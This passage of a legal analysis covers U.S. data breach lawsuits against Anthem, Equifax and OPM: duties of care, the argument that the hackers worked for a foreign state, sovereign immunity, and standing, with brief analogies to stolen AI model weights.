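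The California contract claim also failed in February, but better drafting could fix the defect. Under California law, plaintiffs must identify the terms that the defendant broke. These plaintiffs quoted a notice in which Blue Cross of California promised to protect their information by "physical, electronic, and procedural means", but they had not alleged that the notice was part of their insurance contracts or that the insurer had sent it before the breach. Anthem produced a plan document containing a privacy notice, but the plaintiffs had already argued that this document was not the contract.

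Koh let the plaintiffs amend their complaint. The new version described a privacy policy that, they said, covered all the insurers. It also described Mandiant's findings more bluntly, alleging that Anthem lacked basic security tools and should have discovered the intruders before they removed any data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on this version on 27 May 2016. *Anthem Data Breach MDL Claims Mostly Kept Alive* (Trader, 2016) reported that Koh dismissed only a small portion of the claims, although Mealey's noted that she dismissed some without another chance to amend.

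In *An Assessment of the Anthem Data Breach Litigation Rulings*, Silverman drew practical lessons for defence lawyers from the two decisions. The insurers had not effectively excluded third-party beneficiaries, people who did not sign a contract but whom the parties intended to benefit. This matters in health insurance because an employer often signs the contract and the employees rely on it. Companies also had to consider that their privacy notices could become contract terms.

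Two consumer-protection claims survived from the start, one under New York's law against deceptive business practices and the other under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires plaintiffs to have lost money or property. According to WilmerHale's *Anthem Decision Offers Answers, Raises Questions*, Koh accepted that members suffered an economic injury if their premiums should have paid for better security than Anthem provided. Both statutes already gave consumers a right to sue, so the plaintiffs did not need the kind of permission that Indiana required for negligence suits. In February, Koh permanently dismissed two claims under Kentucky statutes.

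A customer relationship also determined which insurers stayed in the case. Anthem's database held records on members of independent Blue Cross companies, which let their members use one another's networks of doctors when travelling. Koh dismissed three of these companies in February because none of the 98 named plaintiffs had any connection with them. Most of the surviving claims against the others rested on promises to insured people or on what those people had paid for, so a stranger to the insurers could not have brought them.

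### Why Equifax owed a duty to people who were not its customers

Most people in Equifax's files had never chosen to deal with the company. It collected information about them from lenders and other businesses, generally without their knowledge. Only 19 of the 96 consumers named as plaintiffs in *In re Equifax, Inc.* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, claimed to have a contract with Equifax. They based that claim on credit monitoring or identity theft protection they had obtained from it.

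Judge Thomas Thrash first had to decide which state's law applied to the negligence claims. Georgia courts apply Georgia common law, the law judges develop case by case, unless a party relies on another state's statute. None of the plaintiffs did so for these claims, so Georgia common law governed the negligence claims of plaintiffs nationwide.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal statute on credit bureaus, did not help the plaintiffs. It limits when a bureau may "furnish" a consumer report. Thrash held that a bureau furnishes information when it actively passes it on, whereas hackers had stolen this information. Judge Jackson had reasoned similarly about OPM and the Privacy Act. The plaintiffs replied that Equifax's conduct was so egregious that it amounted to furnishing, but they could not say how a court would tell when carelessness became that bad. The hackers also did not reach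 the active credit files. They took names, Social Security numbers and similar details from older data, and courts do not treat such details as a consumer report because they do not bear on whether someone is creditworthy.

The nineteen customers also lost their contract claims. They based those claims on a privacy policy that limited access to personal information to people who needed it, but they did not allege that they had read or known about the policy. Even if the policy was part of Equifax's terms of use, those terms excluded liability for damages. The terms also stated that they were the whole agreement about Equifax's products, which defeated the argument that Equifax had made an additional, unwritten promise.

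Thrash dismissed several other claims. Plaintiffs without a contract could not recover Equifax's profits as unjust enrichment, because they had not given Equifax their information in the expectation that it would bear some cost in return. The nineteen customers could keep that claim as an alternative to their contract claims. Thrash read Georgia's cases to mean that the state's Fair Business Practices Act did not require companies to protect personal data. He rejected Equifax's argument that other states' consumer-protection statutes could not apply to conduct in Georgia, because the plaintiffs had suffered their injuries in those other states.

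Negligence mattered most to people who had no contract with Equifax, and Thrash let that claim proceed. He held that Equifax owed a duty of care because it allegedly "knew of a foreseeable risk" to its systems and failed to take reasonable precautions. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Struts, had released a free patch the day after the flaw became public. The Department of Homeland Security had warned about the flaw, and Equifax had circulated the warning to its staff. The plaintiffs also alleged that the company had suffered several breaches since 2010, that outside experts had called its systems vulnerable, and that it gave security a low priority while selling "data breach solutions" to other businesses.

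Thrash had already reasoned this way in a case over a breach at Home Depot, and another judge had followed him in a case about the restaurant chain Arby's. Both judges relied on *Bradley Center, Inc. v. Wessner*, a 1982 Georgia Supreme Court case. A man who had voluntarily entered a psychiatric hospital told the staff that he wanted to harm his wife. They gave him a weekend pass, and he shot and killed her and another man. The court reasoned that everyone has a duty "to all the world" not to expose others to unreasonable danger, and held that the hospital therefore owed the wife a duty of care. Equifax argued that the case was only about hospitals that control dangerous patients, but Thrash read it as an ordinary application of negligence law.

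Courts normally decide whether a duty exists before asking what the defendant did wrong, but Thrash based the duty partly on Equifax's failure to act on what it knew. Under that rule, a company that never examined its own security could claim it owed no duty. Thrash largely avoided this result by counting well-known attacks on other companies as part of what Equifax knew.

### Hackers as an intervening cause

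Under Georgia law, a criminal's independent act usually breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm, unless the defendant had reasonable grounds to expect such a crime. The judge in the Arby's case had compared a hacked company to a property owner who has reason to expect an attack on visitors and must take ordinary care to protect them.

Judge Thrash found the Equifax theft foreseeable because the company had seen breaches at Target, Anthem and its competitor Experian, and had been breached before itself. He noted that foreseeability is usually a question for a jury, but thought this case might not need one because Equifax had said publicly how much criminals wanted its data.

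Equifax then argued that the identity thieves who used the data were a second group of criminals, further removed from anything it had done. Thrash gave the same answer, because Equifax knew that fraud had followed other breaches. The same issue would arise if someone other than the thief misused stolen model weights. There had been many earlier frauds with stolen Social Security numbers, but an AI developer could argue that nobody had yet used stolen weights in the way the plaintiff described.

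### Using the FTC Act to set the standard

The plaintiffs also claimed negligence per se, in which violating a statute counts as the breach of duty. The plaintiff must belong to the group the statute protects and have suffered the kind of harm it aims to prevent. They based the claim on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Individuals cannot sue under Section 5 directly, but negligence per se lets them use it as a standard in a state-law claim.

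Equifax objected that Section 5 contains no specific rules on data security, but Thrash accepted that poor security can still violate it. Midpage's *In re Equifax, Inc* (2019) lists the authorities for his ruling, including *Wyndham*, in which a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's power to act against a hotel group over inadequate security. Equifax's strongest precedent was *LabMD*, in which the federal appeals court for Georgia had thrown out an FTC security order. Thrash replied that the order had been too vague to enforce, and that the court had not ruled that data security was outside the FTC's authority.

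*LabMD* raises another problem for this theory. The appeals court thought that the FTC had taken its standard of unfairness from the common law of negligence. If so, a plaintiff who uses the FTC Act to define negligence is arguing in a circle, and the Act adds little beyond the idea of reasonable care. The Act is still useful in practice because it supplies a duty in states whose common law may not. Thrash's approach is also hard to reconcile with Koh's. She had treated the fact that only a public official could enforce a statute as a reason to refuse private negligence claims, while he allowed plaintiffs to base a negligence claim on such a statute. They were applying the law of different states, but they also disagreed about what exclusive public enforcement implies. A legislature that gives enforcement to an official may want to keep private plaintiffs out, or may not have thought about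 them.

### The argument that there are too many breaches

Both companies argued that nobody could trace a particular fraud to a particular breach. Equifax called the plaintiffs' account of causation "guesswork at best". It said that more than 1,500 data breaches had occurred in 2017, and that the plaintiffs had mentioned dozens of others, going back to 2013, in their own complaint.

Koh had rejected this argument in the Anthem case, warning of a "perverse incentive" that would mean no single company was ever liable if breaches became common enough. Thrash repeated her warning in his ruling, and the D.C. Circuit later took it from there.

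Thrash also reasoned that plaintiffs who alleged that the Equifax breach led to a fraud were already denying that another breach did, so their complaint did not have to rule out every alternative. Many had bought credit monitoring in direct response to the Equifax breach, an expense that an earlier breach could not explain. Any remaining dispute about the source of a fraud was for a jury to decide.

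The incentive argument is a good reason not to end a case before anyone has seen the evidence, but plaintiffs still need evidence that the breach caused their loss. Georgia law requires proof that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the loss, so the defendant wins if the probabilities are evenly balanced. Suppose someone's Social Security number was in both the Anthem and the Equifax files, and a thief later used it to open an account. If no evidence pointed to either theft, each company could argue that the odds were no better than even, and the victim might recover from neither. Koh warned about this outcome, but both cases settled, so neither judge had to decide how to avoid it at trial. Losses that people incur because of one announced breach are much easier to prove.

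### What McConnell did to the Equifax ruling

Equifax had relied heavily on *McConnell v. Georgia Department of Labor*. A department employee had accidentally emailed about 1,000 people a spreadsheet containing the names, Social Security numbers and contact details of more than 4,700 applicants for unemployment benefits. One of the applicants, Thomas McConnell, sued. Georgia's Court of Appeals held in 2018 that neither the state's statutes nor its case law created a duty to safeguard personal information.

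The Georgia Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, and Equifax asked Thrash to wait for the outcome, but he went ahead. He thought it "very unlikely" that the state's highest court would free a national credit bureau from any obligation to protect people's data. He also found that the facts differed, because McConnell had not alleged that the department knew of a risk and ignored it. The Court of Appeals had drawn the same distinction in an earlier round of *McConnell*, when it discussed his Home Depot ruling.

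On 20 May 2019 the Georgia Supreme Court ruled against McConnell. According to Midpage's *Dep't of Labor v. Mcconnell* (2019), the court held that he had not identified a duty that the department owed him, and that the Georgia statutes he cited did not create one. It also disapproved the statement in *Wessner* about a general duty to all the world, on which Thrash had based his reasoning.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the decision went. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Georgia Supreme Court Adds to Patchwork of State Data Privacy Laws* (2019) says it means that Georgia businesses have no duty to safeguard the personal information they collect. Frost Brown Todd's *Georgia Disallows State Law Claims for Negligent Disclosure of Personal Data* gives a narrower interpretation, noting that the justices expressly left some questions about duty undecided.

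The narrow reading of *McConnell* is more convincing. An employee who attaches the wrong file to an email is very different from a company that leaves a known flaw open for months, and the justices did not have to decide whether a known risk creates a duty. Even so, *McConnell* greatly weakened Thrash's ruling. He had started from a duty owed to everyone and then considered whether Equifax had met it, but after May 2019 a Georgia plaintiff needed a narrower source of duty, such as a relationship with the defendant. The FTC Act claim was less vulnerable because the plaintiff in *McConnell* had relied on Georgia statutes.

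Thrash did not have to revisit the question because the parties proposed a settlement. On 22 July 2019 he ordered that the class be notified of it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement* (2020). His ruling on duty is still published, but lawyers who cite it must also address *McConnell*.

Courts in Georgia have since moved back towards his result. In *Collins v. Athens Orthopedic Clinic* (2019), the Supreme Court of Georgia revived a lawsuit by patients whose records a hacker had stolen, but it considered only whether they had suffered an injury. The federal appeals court for the region addressed the question of duty in *Ramirez v. The Paradies Shops* (2023), and held that an employer must protect its employees' sensitive data when a breach is reasonably foreseeable.

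A Georgia appeals court first recognised such a duty in October 2025, in *Bland v. Urology of Greater Atlanta*. The case concerned a 2021 breach affecting more than 79,000 patients and employees (Bloomberg Law, *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal*, 2025). The judges found *Ramirez* persuasive. It was enough for the plaintiffs to allege that medical identity theft was a growing crime, and that the practice knew of the risk and could have prevented the breach (Berlinger and Cole, *Emerging issues in data breach litigation*, 2025). The decision gives no guidance on which security measures would satisfy the duty (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, 2026).

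The reasoning in *Bland* resembles Thrash's, but without the duty to all the world. Because an intermediate court decided *Bland*, Georgia's Supreme Court could still reject it. Meanwhile, Mealey's reported in January 2026 that a federal judge in Georgia had allowed three workers to pursue a negligence claim over a 2023 breach at their employer, while dismissing their other claims.

### Pennsylvania's answer

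The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had already recognised a duty in *Dittman v. UPMC* in November 2018, two months before Thrash's ruling. Employees sued the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center after thieves took the Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former staff and used some of the data to file false tax returns. The employer had required staff to provide the information as a condition of their jobs.

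Two lower courts had refused to recognise a duty, and their reasons are the main case against one. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of lawsuits and saw no accepted standard of reasonable security for judging companies. He said that hacked organisations are also victims and already have good reason to protect their data. Like Koh in the Indiana claim, he thought the legislature had already settled the question, since Pennsylvania's breach statute only required companies to notify people and left enforcement to the attorney general. He cited *Cooney*, a 2010 decision in which an Illinois appeals court refused to create a new duty for similar reasons. The intermediate appeals court added that it made little sense to impose large costs on employers when no amount of spending could prevent every breach.

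A dissenting appeals judge, John Musmanno, answered that a duty of care can be worthwhile without preventing all harm. This is a strong reply, because negligence law has never required perfect safety. The complaint about missing standards has also weakened as security frameworks and audits have multiplied, although juries may still struggle to apply the frameworks.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania unanimously reversed the lower courts. According to Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court's Dittman Ruling Makes It Harder To Dismiss Data Breach*, the justices said they were applying "the existing duty to a novel factual scenario" rather than creating a new one. That duty requires people who create a risk by their own actions to take reasonable care to keep it from harming others. The employer had actively collected the data and stored it on internet-connected computers, allegedly without adequate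 protection. Ropes & Gray (2019) noted that no state supreme court had previously recognised a negligence-based duty to safeguard personal information outside health care.

Pennsylvania and Indiana had similar statutes that let only the attorney general enforce the rules on notifying people after a breach. The Pennsylvania justices still found a duty in the common law, while the federal judges interpreting Indiana law took the legislature's silence to mean that there was none. The result of a breach lawsuit can therefore depend on which state's law applies and on whether a state or federal court interprets it.

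### Four sources of a duty

A contract creates the clearest duty, but only to the people it covers and only as far as its terms allow. Anthem's members could eventually rely on written promises, while Equifax's customers had a contract with a clause that excluded damages. Plaintiffs without a written promise may still be able to claim an implied one, as in *Bland*, where the court allowed a claim that a medical practice implicitly promises to protect information that patients must provide to get treatment.

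A relationship can create a duty to protect data without any promise. Employers and medical practices hold information that people have to give them, and those people cannot check or improve the security themselves. Such a relationship is now the safest basis for a negligence claim in Georgia, but it does not establish a duty to strangers.

Statutes vary most in how much they help plaintiffs. California's Unfair Competition Law lets consumers sue directly, the FTC Act helps only where a court accepts negligence per se, and Indiana's breach statute worked against the people it was meant to protect. The plaintiff must also be someone the statute protects. The FTC Act protects consumers from poor security for their own information, so someone injured with a stolen AI model would have to persuade a court that it covers them too.

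Creating a risk is the broadest source of a duty of care and the most open to dispute. *Dittman* supports it, and *McConnell* rejects its widest form. The idea would fit developers of dangerous AI models quite naturally, because they make what thieves want and choose how to store it. Banks that had issued payment cards to people in Equifax's files brought a separate claim of this broader kind. *Northern District of Georgia Rules in Equifax Data Breach Cases* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2019) describes Thrash's ruling that Equifax owed these banks a duty of care too, since it had known of a foreseeable risk and failed to act. The banks were not the people in the files, so their position is closer to that of someone hurt by a stolen model. But the hackers had taken numbers from cards the banks had issued, so the banks had more of a connection to the stolen data than a stranger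 would.

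## Did it help the defendants that the hackers worked for a foreign state?

It helped for a while in the OPM case. In 2017 Judge Jackson dismissed the lawsuits against OPM and KeyPoint partly because the hackers were probably spies, and she saw no reason to expect spies to defraud the people whose records they stole. The D.C. Circuit rejected that reasoning 2–1 in 2019. Anthem and Equifax settled before prosecutors charged anyone, so no court decided whether a foreign attacker weakened the claims against them.

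American law makes foreign states immune from almost any lawsuit over a hack carried out from abroad, so the people affected could realistically sue only the hacked organisation.

### Would spies commit identity theft?

The espionage argument concerns standing, and it matters most for people whose stolen data has not yet been misused. They can sue over a future harm if they face a substantial risk of it, and judges assess that risk by considering what the hacker probably wanted.

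Shortly before Jackson ruled, the D.C. Circuit had held in *Attias v. CareFirst*, a case about a hacked health insurer, that the hack itself and the kind of data involved were enough to show a substantial risk of identity theft. It borrowed a question from an earlier case about the department store Neiman Marcus: why would hackers steal consumers' private information, if not to commit fraud sooner or later?

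Judge Jackson saw the OPM breach differently from the Neiman Marcus breach, in which fraudsters had already used about 9,200 of the 350,000 exposed cards. OPM's forms did not ask for working card numbers. She found only two questions in the 127-page security clearance questionnaire that called for account numbers, both about debts or accounts that already had problems. She also cited a House committee report, remarks by officials and newspaper articles that pointed to China. At least thirteen of the original complaints had mentioned reports that China was responsible, but the merged complaints did not say who the hackers were.

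Jackson said she was not deciding who had carried out the attack. She held only that she could not presume a motive of fraud, and that without this presumption the plaintiffs had not shown why identity theft was likely. She admitted that standing was "a very close and difficult question."

On appeal, Judge Williams would have reached the same result for most of the plaintiffs. He relied on two Supreme Court decisions about how plausible a complaint must be. In *Twombly* (2007), the plaintiffs inferred a conspiracy from companies' similar behavior, but competitors often behave alike without conspiring. In *Iqbal* (2009), the plaintiff claimed that officials had discriminated against Arab Muslim men detained after the September 11 attacks, but ordinary law enforcement could also explain the detentions. In both cases an obvious alternative explanation made the claim implausible, and Williams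 thought espionage was the obvious explanation for the OPM hack.

He gave two reasons why a spy service would not commit fraud as well. The sums were trivial for a government running a complex and risky operation. One plaintiff, Travis Arnold, had reported a loss of about $125. Fraud would also endanger the operation, because victims would notice it and change their details.

Williams also noted that the plaintiffs filed their merged complaint almost two years after the main theft and still alleged neither an unusual rate of identity theft nor a common pattern in the frauds. He thought any pattern would have been easy to find among 21.5 million potential victims. He made an exception for people who had paid for protection soon after the breach, when they could reasonably have feared fraud.

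The other two D.C. Circuit judges, David Tatel and Patricia Millett, formed the majority. They first held that Jackson should not have done her own research into the hackers and used it to help the defendants, because nobody had pleaded the attackers' identity.

The majority in the OPM appeal thought the espionage argument failed even if China was responsible, because a government can want files for espionage while its hackers also want to steal identities. In *Iqbal* and *Twombly*, by contrast, the alternative explanation and the plaintiffs' account could not both be true. The hackers' intentions also mattered less once several people whose files were stolen had reported false tax returns and new accounts in their names. The majority still saw a risk after two years without a clear pattern of fraud, because these hackers had been patient and nobody can replace a birth date or a fingerprint.

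### How well the two views hold up

Williams's point about secrecy is the defendants' best argument. An intelligence service has good reason to keep files like OPM's away from fraudsters. But the argument works only if the service controls everyone who hacks for it, and a hired hacker might sell copies without its permission.

In its March 2017 indictment over the Yahoo breach, the Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two hackers who had allegedly worked with them. Prosecutors said that one of the hackers had also searched Yahoo users' emails for credit card and gift card numbers to make money for himself. This does not show that the OPM hackers did the same, but it makes it hard to agree with Williams that a mixture of spying and fraud is "fanciful".

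Williams also quoted the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2018), which the business federation filed in support of OPM and KeyPoint, on how states often steal personal data to spy on people. The passage came from White House economists' list of types of attacker. The sentence before it says that states in need of funds may also demand ransoms or steal money electronically. That may fit North Korea, which is on the same list, better than China.

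Williams's point that 3.3% of people suffer identity theft every year anyway is harder to answer, because it means that a few plaintiffs' accounts of fraud prove very little. He added that some plaintiffs had almost certainly had their homes broken into since the breach, and nobody would blame the hackers for that. The majority relied on the accounts of fraud to show that the risk was substantial, but did not address the background rate of identity theft.

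However, the missing pattern proves less than Williams thought. If the hack had caused 20,000 extra identity thefts in a year, the usual total of about 700,000 would have risen by less than 3%, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could not have detected this without surveying a very large number of people. But 20,000 victims among 21.5 million people is a risk of about one in a thousand, which is hard to call substantial. A substantial increase would probably have been noticeable.

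Jackson's numerical argument was less convincing. She compared the twenty plaintiffs who reported fraud with everyone in the files, but the complaint described the experiences of only thirty-eight people. Her comparison therefore treats all the others as if they had reported no fraud.

The majority was right to be wary of a judge's own research. One of the articles Jackson cited reported that the Chinese government had arrested hackers it blamed for the OPM breach, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they worked for that government. But the procedural answer may not protect plaintiffs in other cases. The majority accepted the complaint's facts because the defendants had not disputed them, and Jackson pointed out that a judge may look beyond the complaint when deciding whether she has jurisdiction. A company that attached an indictment of foreign officers to its motion would be in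 a stronger position.

In *When a Cyberattack Might Be Espionage*, a note for the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, Wehner (2019) considered the ruling significant because it avoided creating a class of state-sponsored attacks over which nobody could have standing to sue. He wrote that "speculation" about a state attacker would not stop people from recovering their losses. Formal charges are more than speculation, so the question remains partly open, even without the Supreme Court's later changes to the law of standing.

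The judges argued almost entirely about fraud, although Williams's account of what spies might do with the files included extorting people, watching them and recruiting them as agents. Several plaintiffs said they feared for their safety, and one said the FBI had told her that the Islamic State had obtained her information. If that information came from OPM's files, the thieves had not kept it secret. Jackson found these fears too speculative, and the D.C. Circuit did not need to rule on them because the risk of identity theft was enough.

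Williams's reasoning could also help an AI company. A government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason not to share it with criminals, so the company could argue that the theft did not make criminal misuse likely.

### The CareFirst and Marriott lawsuits

In other breaches with suspected links to foreign states, courts have still presumed that the hackers wanted to commit fraud. Security researchers had suspected Chinese hackers in the CareFirst breach too, but Jackson treated it as an ordinary domestic crime when she explained why *Attias* did not settle the OPM case. She thought the appeals judges in *Attias* had not tried to address breaches that might be state-sponsored.

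When Attorney General Barr announced the Equifax charges on 10 February 2020, he named the hotel company Marriott among China's targets. Eleven days later, Judge Grimm of the federal trial court in Maryland ruled on Marriott's motion to dismiss its customers' claims. He accepted four separate grounds for standing and dismissed only one of the ten test claims, a negligence claim under Illinois law.

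The stolen data included passport and payment card numbers. According to the law firm Orrick (2020), Grimm found the threat of identity theft imminent because the hackers had targeted personal information and some plaintiffs had already suffered identity theft. Neither reason depends on whether the hackers worked for a foreign state.

A state attacker may even help plaintiffs under this approach. In *Beck v. McDonald* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers Maryland denied standing to patients after a laptop with their records disappeared from a veterans' hospital. The patients had no evidence that the thief wanted the records and not just the computer, or that anyone had misused the data. An intelligence service steals a database for its contents, so plaintiffs would not face the first problem.

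Anthem missed its best opportunity to raise the espionage argument. Judge Koh ruled on the motions to dismiss in February and May 2016, but state regulators did not announce who they thought was behind the breach until January 2017. Anthem settled with the plaintiffs later that year.

### What the insurance regulators said about Anthem

State insurance departments regulate American insurers and can examine their conduct. Indiana's department called an examination of Anthem on 26 February 2015, a month after the company discovered the breach, according to the Alaska Department of Commerce's document on the examination. The examiners were to assess Anthem's security before the breach, its response, and the steps it took to limit the harm. Seven states led the work. All 56 members of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners took part, according to the association's *States Combine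 Resources to Reach Anthem Settlement*.

California published the findings on 6 January 2017. According to Digital Commerce 360, a trade publication, the examiners had concluded "with a significant degree of confidence" that the attacker was acting for a foreign government, but their report gave few details about which government or why it would want a health insurer's records. Fortune (2017) wrote that a foreign government had probably recruited the hacker. A hacker recruited this way might also have private interests.

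Government Technology reported that the examiners found Anthem had taken reasonable steps to protect its data before the breach and had responded effectively afterwards. Dave Jones, California's insurance commissioner and one of the seven who led the examination, said that "insurers and regulators alone cannot stop foreign government assisted cyberattacks". He asked the federal government to hold foreign governments accountable, as it had just done over Russian hacking during the 2016 election.

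The foreign attacker gave regulators a reason not to condemn Anthem's past security, but they required the company to strengthen it and to offer credit protection to everyone affected. Anthem was paying more than $260 million for security improvements and other measures after the breach, according to the California department's announcement, which YubaNet (2017) reprinted.

The finding of reasonable security is hard to reconcile with the plaintiffs' claim that Mandiant concluded the opposite in its report. The plaintiffs were trying to win a lawsuit and the regulators were announcing a settlement they had negotiated, so neither account is neutral. The examiners themselves found that the attacker had exploited specific weaknesses. Their finding of reasonable security would not have bound a jury, but Anthem's lawyers would have wanted the jury to see it.

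### Why victims cannot sue the foreign state

Under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, a foreign state is immune from suit in American courts unless one of the Act's exceptions applies. The exception for noncommercial torts looks most promising after a hack. It covers personal injury, death, and damage to or loss of property "occurring in the United States" because of a wrongful act by a foreign state or its officials.

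In the leading case on hacking, an American citizen born in Ethiopia, who used the name Kidane in court, sued Ethiopia under the federal Wiretap Act and Maryland's privacy law. He was living in Maryland in late 2012 or early 2013 when he opened an email attachment that Ethiopia had allegedly sent. It installed FinSpy, spyware sold only to governments, which recorded what he and his family did on the computer and communicated with a server in Ethiopia.

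In *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia*, Henderson (2017) wrote for a unanimous D.C. Circuit panel that Ethiopia was immune. Under the court's precedents, the exception to immunity for torts applies only if the entire tort occurred in the United States, including the act that led to the injury. The infection of Kidane's computer was completed in Maryland when he opened the attachment, but the programming, the sending of the email and the intent to spy all occurred abroad.

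Kidane compared the email to a package of anthrax mailed from overseas. In an earlier case, the same court had suggested that the harm from such a package would occur entirely in the United States. Henderson replied that this remark was not binding. She also distinguished two cases in which courts had let victims' families sue. In one, gunmen allegedly directed by a Taiwanese admiral had killed a man in California. In the other, Chilean agents had allegedly built and detonated a car bomb in Washington. The killers in both cases had committed the wrong in the United States. She noted that Congress had created the exception mainly for traffic accidents and similar torts within the country.

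EFF (2017), the digital rights group whose lawyers helped represent Kidane, asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that states can now use the internet and drones to act on American territory without sending anyone there. Hayward (2017), in *Misinterpreting the 'Entire Tort' Requirement of the FSIA's Noncommercial Tort Exception*, called the decision a dramatic and unexplained departure from precedent. The rule produces odd results. Kidane might have been able to sue if an Ethiopian agent living in Maryland had decided to spy on him and installed the program by hand, but he could not sue over the same program because it arrived by email from abroad.

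A lawsuit against China over the Anthem or Equifax breach would run into the same rule, at least in the D.C. Circuit, if the hackers worked from abroad as prosecutors' accounts suggest. Stolen personal data also may not count as personal injury or lost property. The Act separately preserves immunity for claims arising from deceit, which might include a deceptive email, though Henderson did not need to decide that point. The victims could try suing the indicted hackers as individuals, but they would have little hope of collecting any money.

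The same immunity would probably protect a government that stole model weights over the internet. If the government instead recruited an employee to copy them inside the United States, the victims would have a better argument against immunity, although the planning might still have taken place abroad.

### Is it fair to blame an organisation that a foreign state hacked?

When a court cannot reach the foreign state, it can either leave the loss with the people whose data was stolen or make the breached organisation, which was also a victim, bear some of it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to making companies pay, telling the D.C. Circuit that "no company" was "immune from attack" and quoting former FBI director Robert Mueller's view that every company either had been hacked or would be. The Chamber counted more than 1,300 significant breaches in the United States in 2017, nearly 45%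 more than the year before, even though companies were spending more on security. It also complained that lawyers were judging contractors' security in hindsight. Jones, a regulator, agreed with at least part of this when he said that insurers could not stop foreign governments by themselves.

The D.C. Circuit majority answered that OPM, on the facts alleged, had "effectively left the door to its records unlocked". The same could be said of Equifax, because the hackers got in through a flaw that had a free patch. Anyone who argues that nobody can stop an intelligence service has to explain why these breaches took so little skill.

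The Chamber's figures do not settle the dispute, because careful companies may lose less than careless ones even though every company is attacked. But the image of an unlocked door leaves out that a government seeking one particular database may come back with better tools, while a criminal who finds the door locked may try an easier target. Equifax could have argued that the Chinese military would have found another way in even if the company had installed the patch. A jury that believed this would find that the missing patch did not cause the loss.

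The defence that the hackers worked for a foreign state is more convincing about how they got in than about how much they took. The Equifax hackers spent weeks inside the network, and the OPM plaintiffs alleged that the intruders there went undetected for nearly a year. Even if neither organisation could have kept a determined state out, better monitoring might have caught the hackers in that time, and encryption might have made some of the stolen data useless.

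## Who can sue in federal court after TransUnion v. Ramirez?

People can sue for damages in federal court if someone has misused their stolen data and they can connect the misuse to the breach. They can usually also sue if the thieves have put the data up for sale. If they face only a risk of fraud, whether they can sue now depends on the court. The Supreme Court majority in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) reasoned that a risk of future harm does not by itself let someone sue for damages, and appeals courts disagree about what else a breach victim must show. The rulings that kept the OPM and Equifax plaintiffs in court predate *TransUnion*, and both relied on the risk of identity theft.

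### When a substantial risk was enough

The test for future harm comes from *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). The plaintiffs were lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad, and some had paid to travel to talk in person. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs' claimed injury depended on a string of guesses about what officials and judges would do. It also held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that might never come. In a footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead.

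Hacked companies argued from *Clapper* that the risk of identity theft was also speculative, because it depended on what unknown criminals chose to do. Plaintiffs answered that people who steal Social Security numbers are fairly predictable. The federal appeals courts disagreed with one another. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, the First, Second, Third, Fourth and Eighth Circuits had found an increased risk of identity theft insufficient for the right to sue, while the Sixth, Seventh, Ninth and D.C. Circuits had held that it could be enough.

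Differences in the facts explain some of this division. In the Third Circuit's case, *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011), a hacker had got through a payroll company's firewall, but nobody knew whether the hacker had read or copied anything. In *Attias* (2017), the thieves had allegedly taken everything they needed to impersonate CareFirst's customers, so the D.C. Circuit found that harm did not depend on a long series of uncertain events.

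The D.C. Circuit applied *Attias* to the OPM breach in 2019 and held that the stolen data and the frauds already reported made the risk of identity theft to the other plaintiffs substantial, "at least at this early stage". Reasonable spending to guard against that risk therefore also counted as an injury. One plaintiff, Kelly Flynn, bought credit monitoring in July 2015, before free protection began for victims of the breaches announced that June. A court could not remove the risk of identity theft, but it could order OPM or KeyPoint to repay costs like hers, which satisfied the requirement that a court be able to remedy the injury.

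The Treasury employees' union had standing on a different basis, its members' claim that they had lost a constitutional right to informational privacy. The D.C. Circuit assumed that this right existed, because judges deciding standing assume that the plaintiff's legal theory is right, and it treated the loss as an injury. The court also found a substantial risk of another theft, because OPM's inspector general was still reporting poor compliance with security rules at the end of 2015.

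### The Equifax ruling of 3 June 2021

In the Equifax case, the appeals court considered standing only after the parties had settled. Shiyang Huang, one of 388 objectors in a class of about 147 million, argued that the court had no power to approve the settlement. A federal court cannot approve a class settlement if no named plaintiff has standing. Huang said that people whose identities had not been stolen had no injury, and that the settlement could not help them because it would not stop thieves.

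Writing for a panel of the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, Martin (2021) rejected both arguments in *In re Equifax Inc. Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*. The hackers had allegedly taken 145.5 million Social Security numbers, 146.6 million birth dates and 17.6 million driver's licence numbers. Given the amount and kind of data, the court had "no hesitation" in finding a substantial risk of identity theft. Dozens of the named plaintiffs said they had already suffered identity theft, which strengthened the case for the others. The court added that plaintiffs did not need such evidence if the risk was high enough.

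Many other plaintiffs had spent time or money on credit freezes, credit monitoring and checking their accounts. Under the circuit's precedents, these efforts count as injuries if the risk that prompted them does. This also answered Huang's point about thieves, because the plaintiffs had sued Equifax to recover their losses from the breach, and the settlement offered to reimburse those losses.

The court considered only the plaintiffs' allegations. Huang argued that they should have produced evidence by the time the trial judge gave final approval, but the court left that question open because Huang had not disputed any of their facts.

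### What TransUnion decided

The Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion* twenty-two days later. TransUnion, one of Equifax's main competitors, sold a product that warned businesses if a customer might be on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The product checked customers against the list using only their first and last names. When Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011, the dealer ran a credit check, saw the warning and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name.

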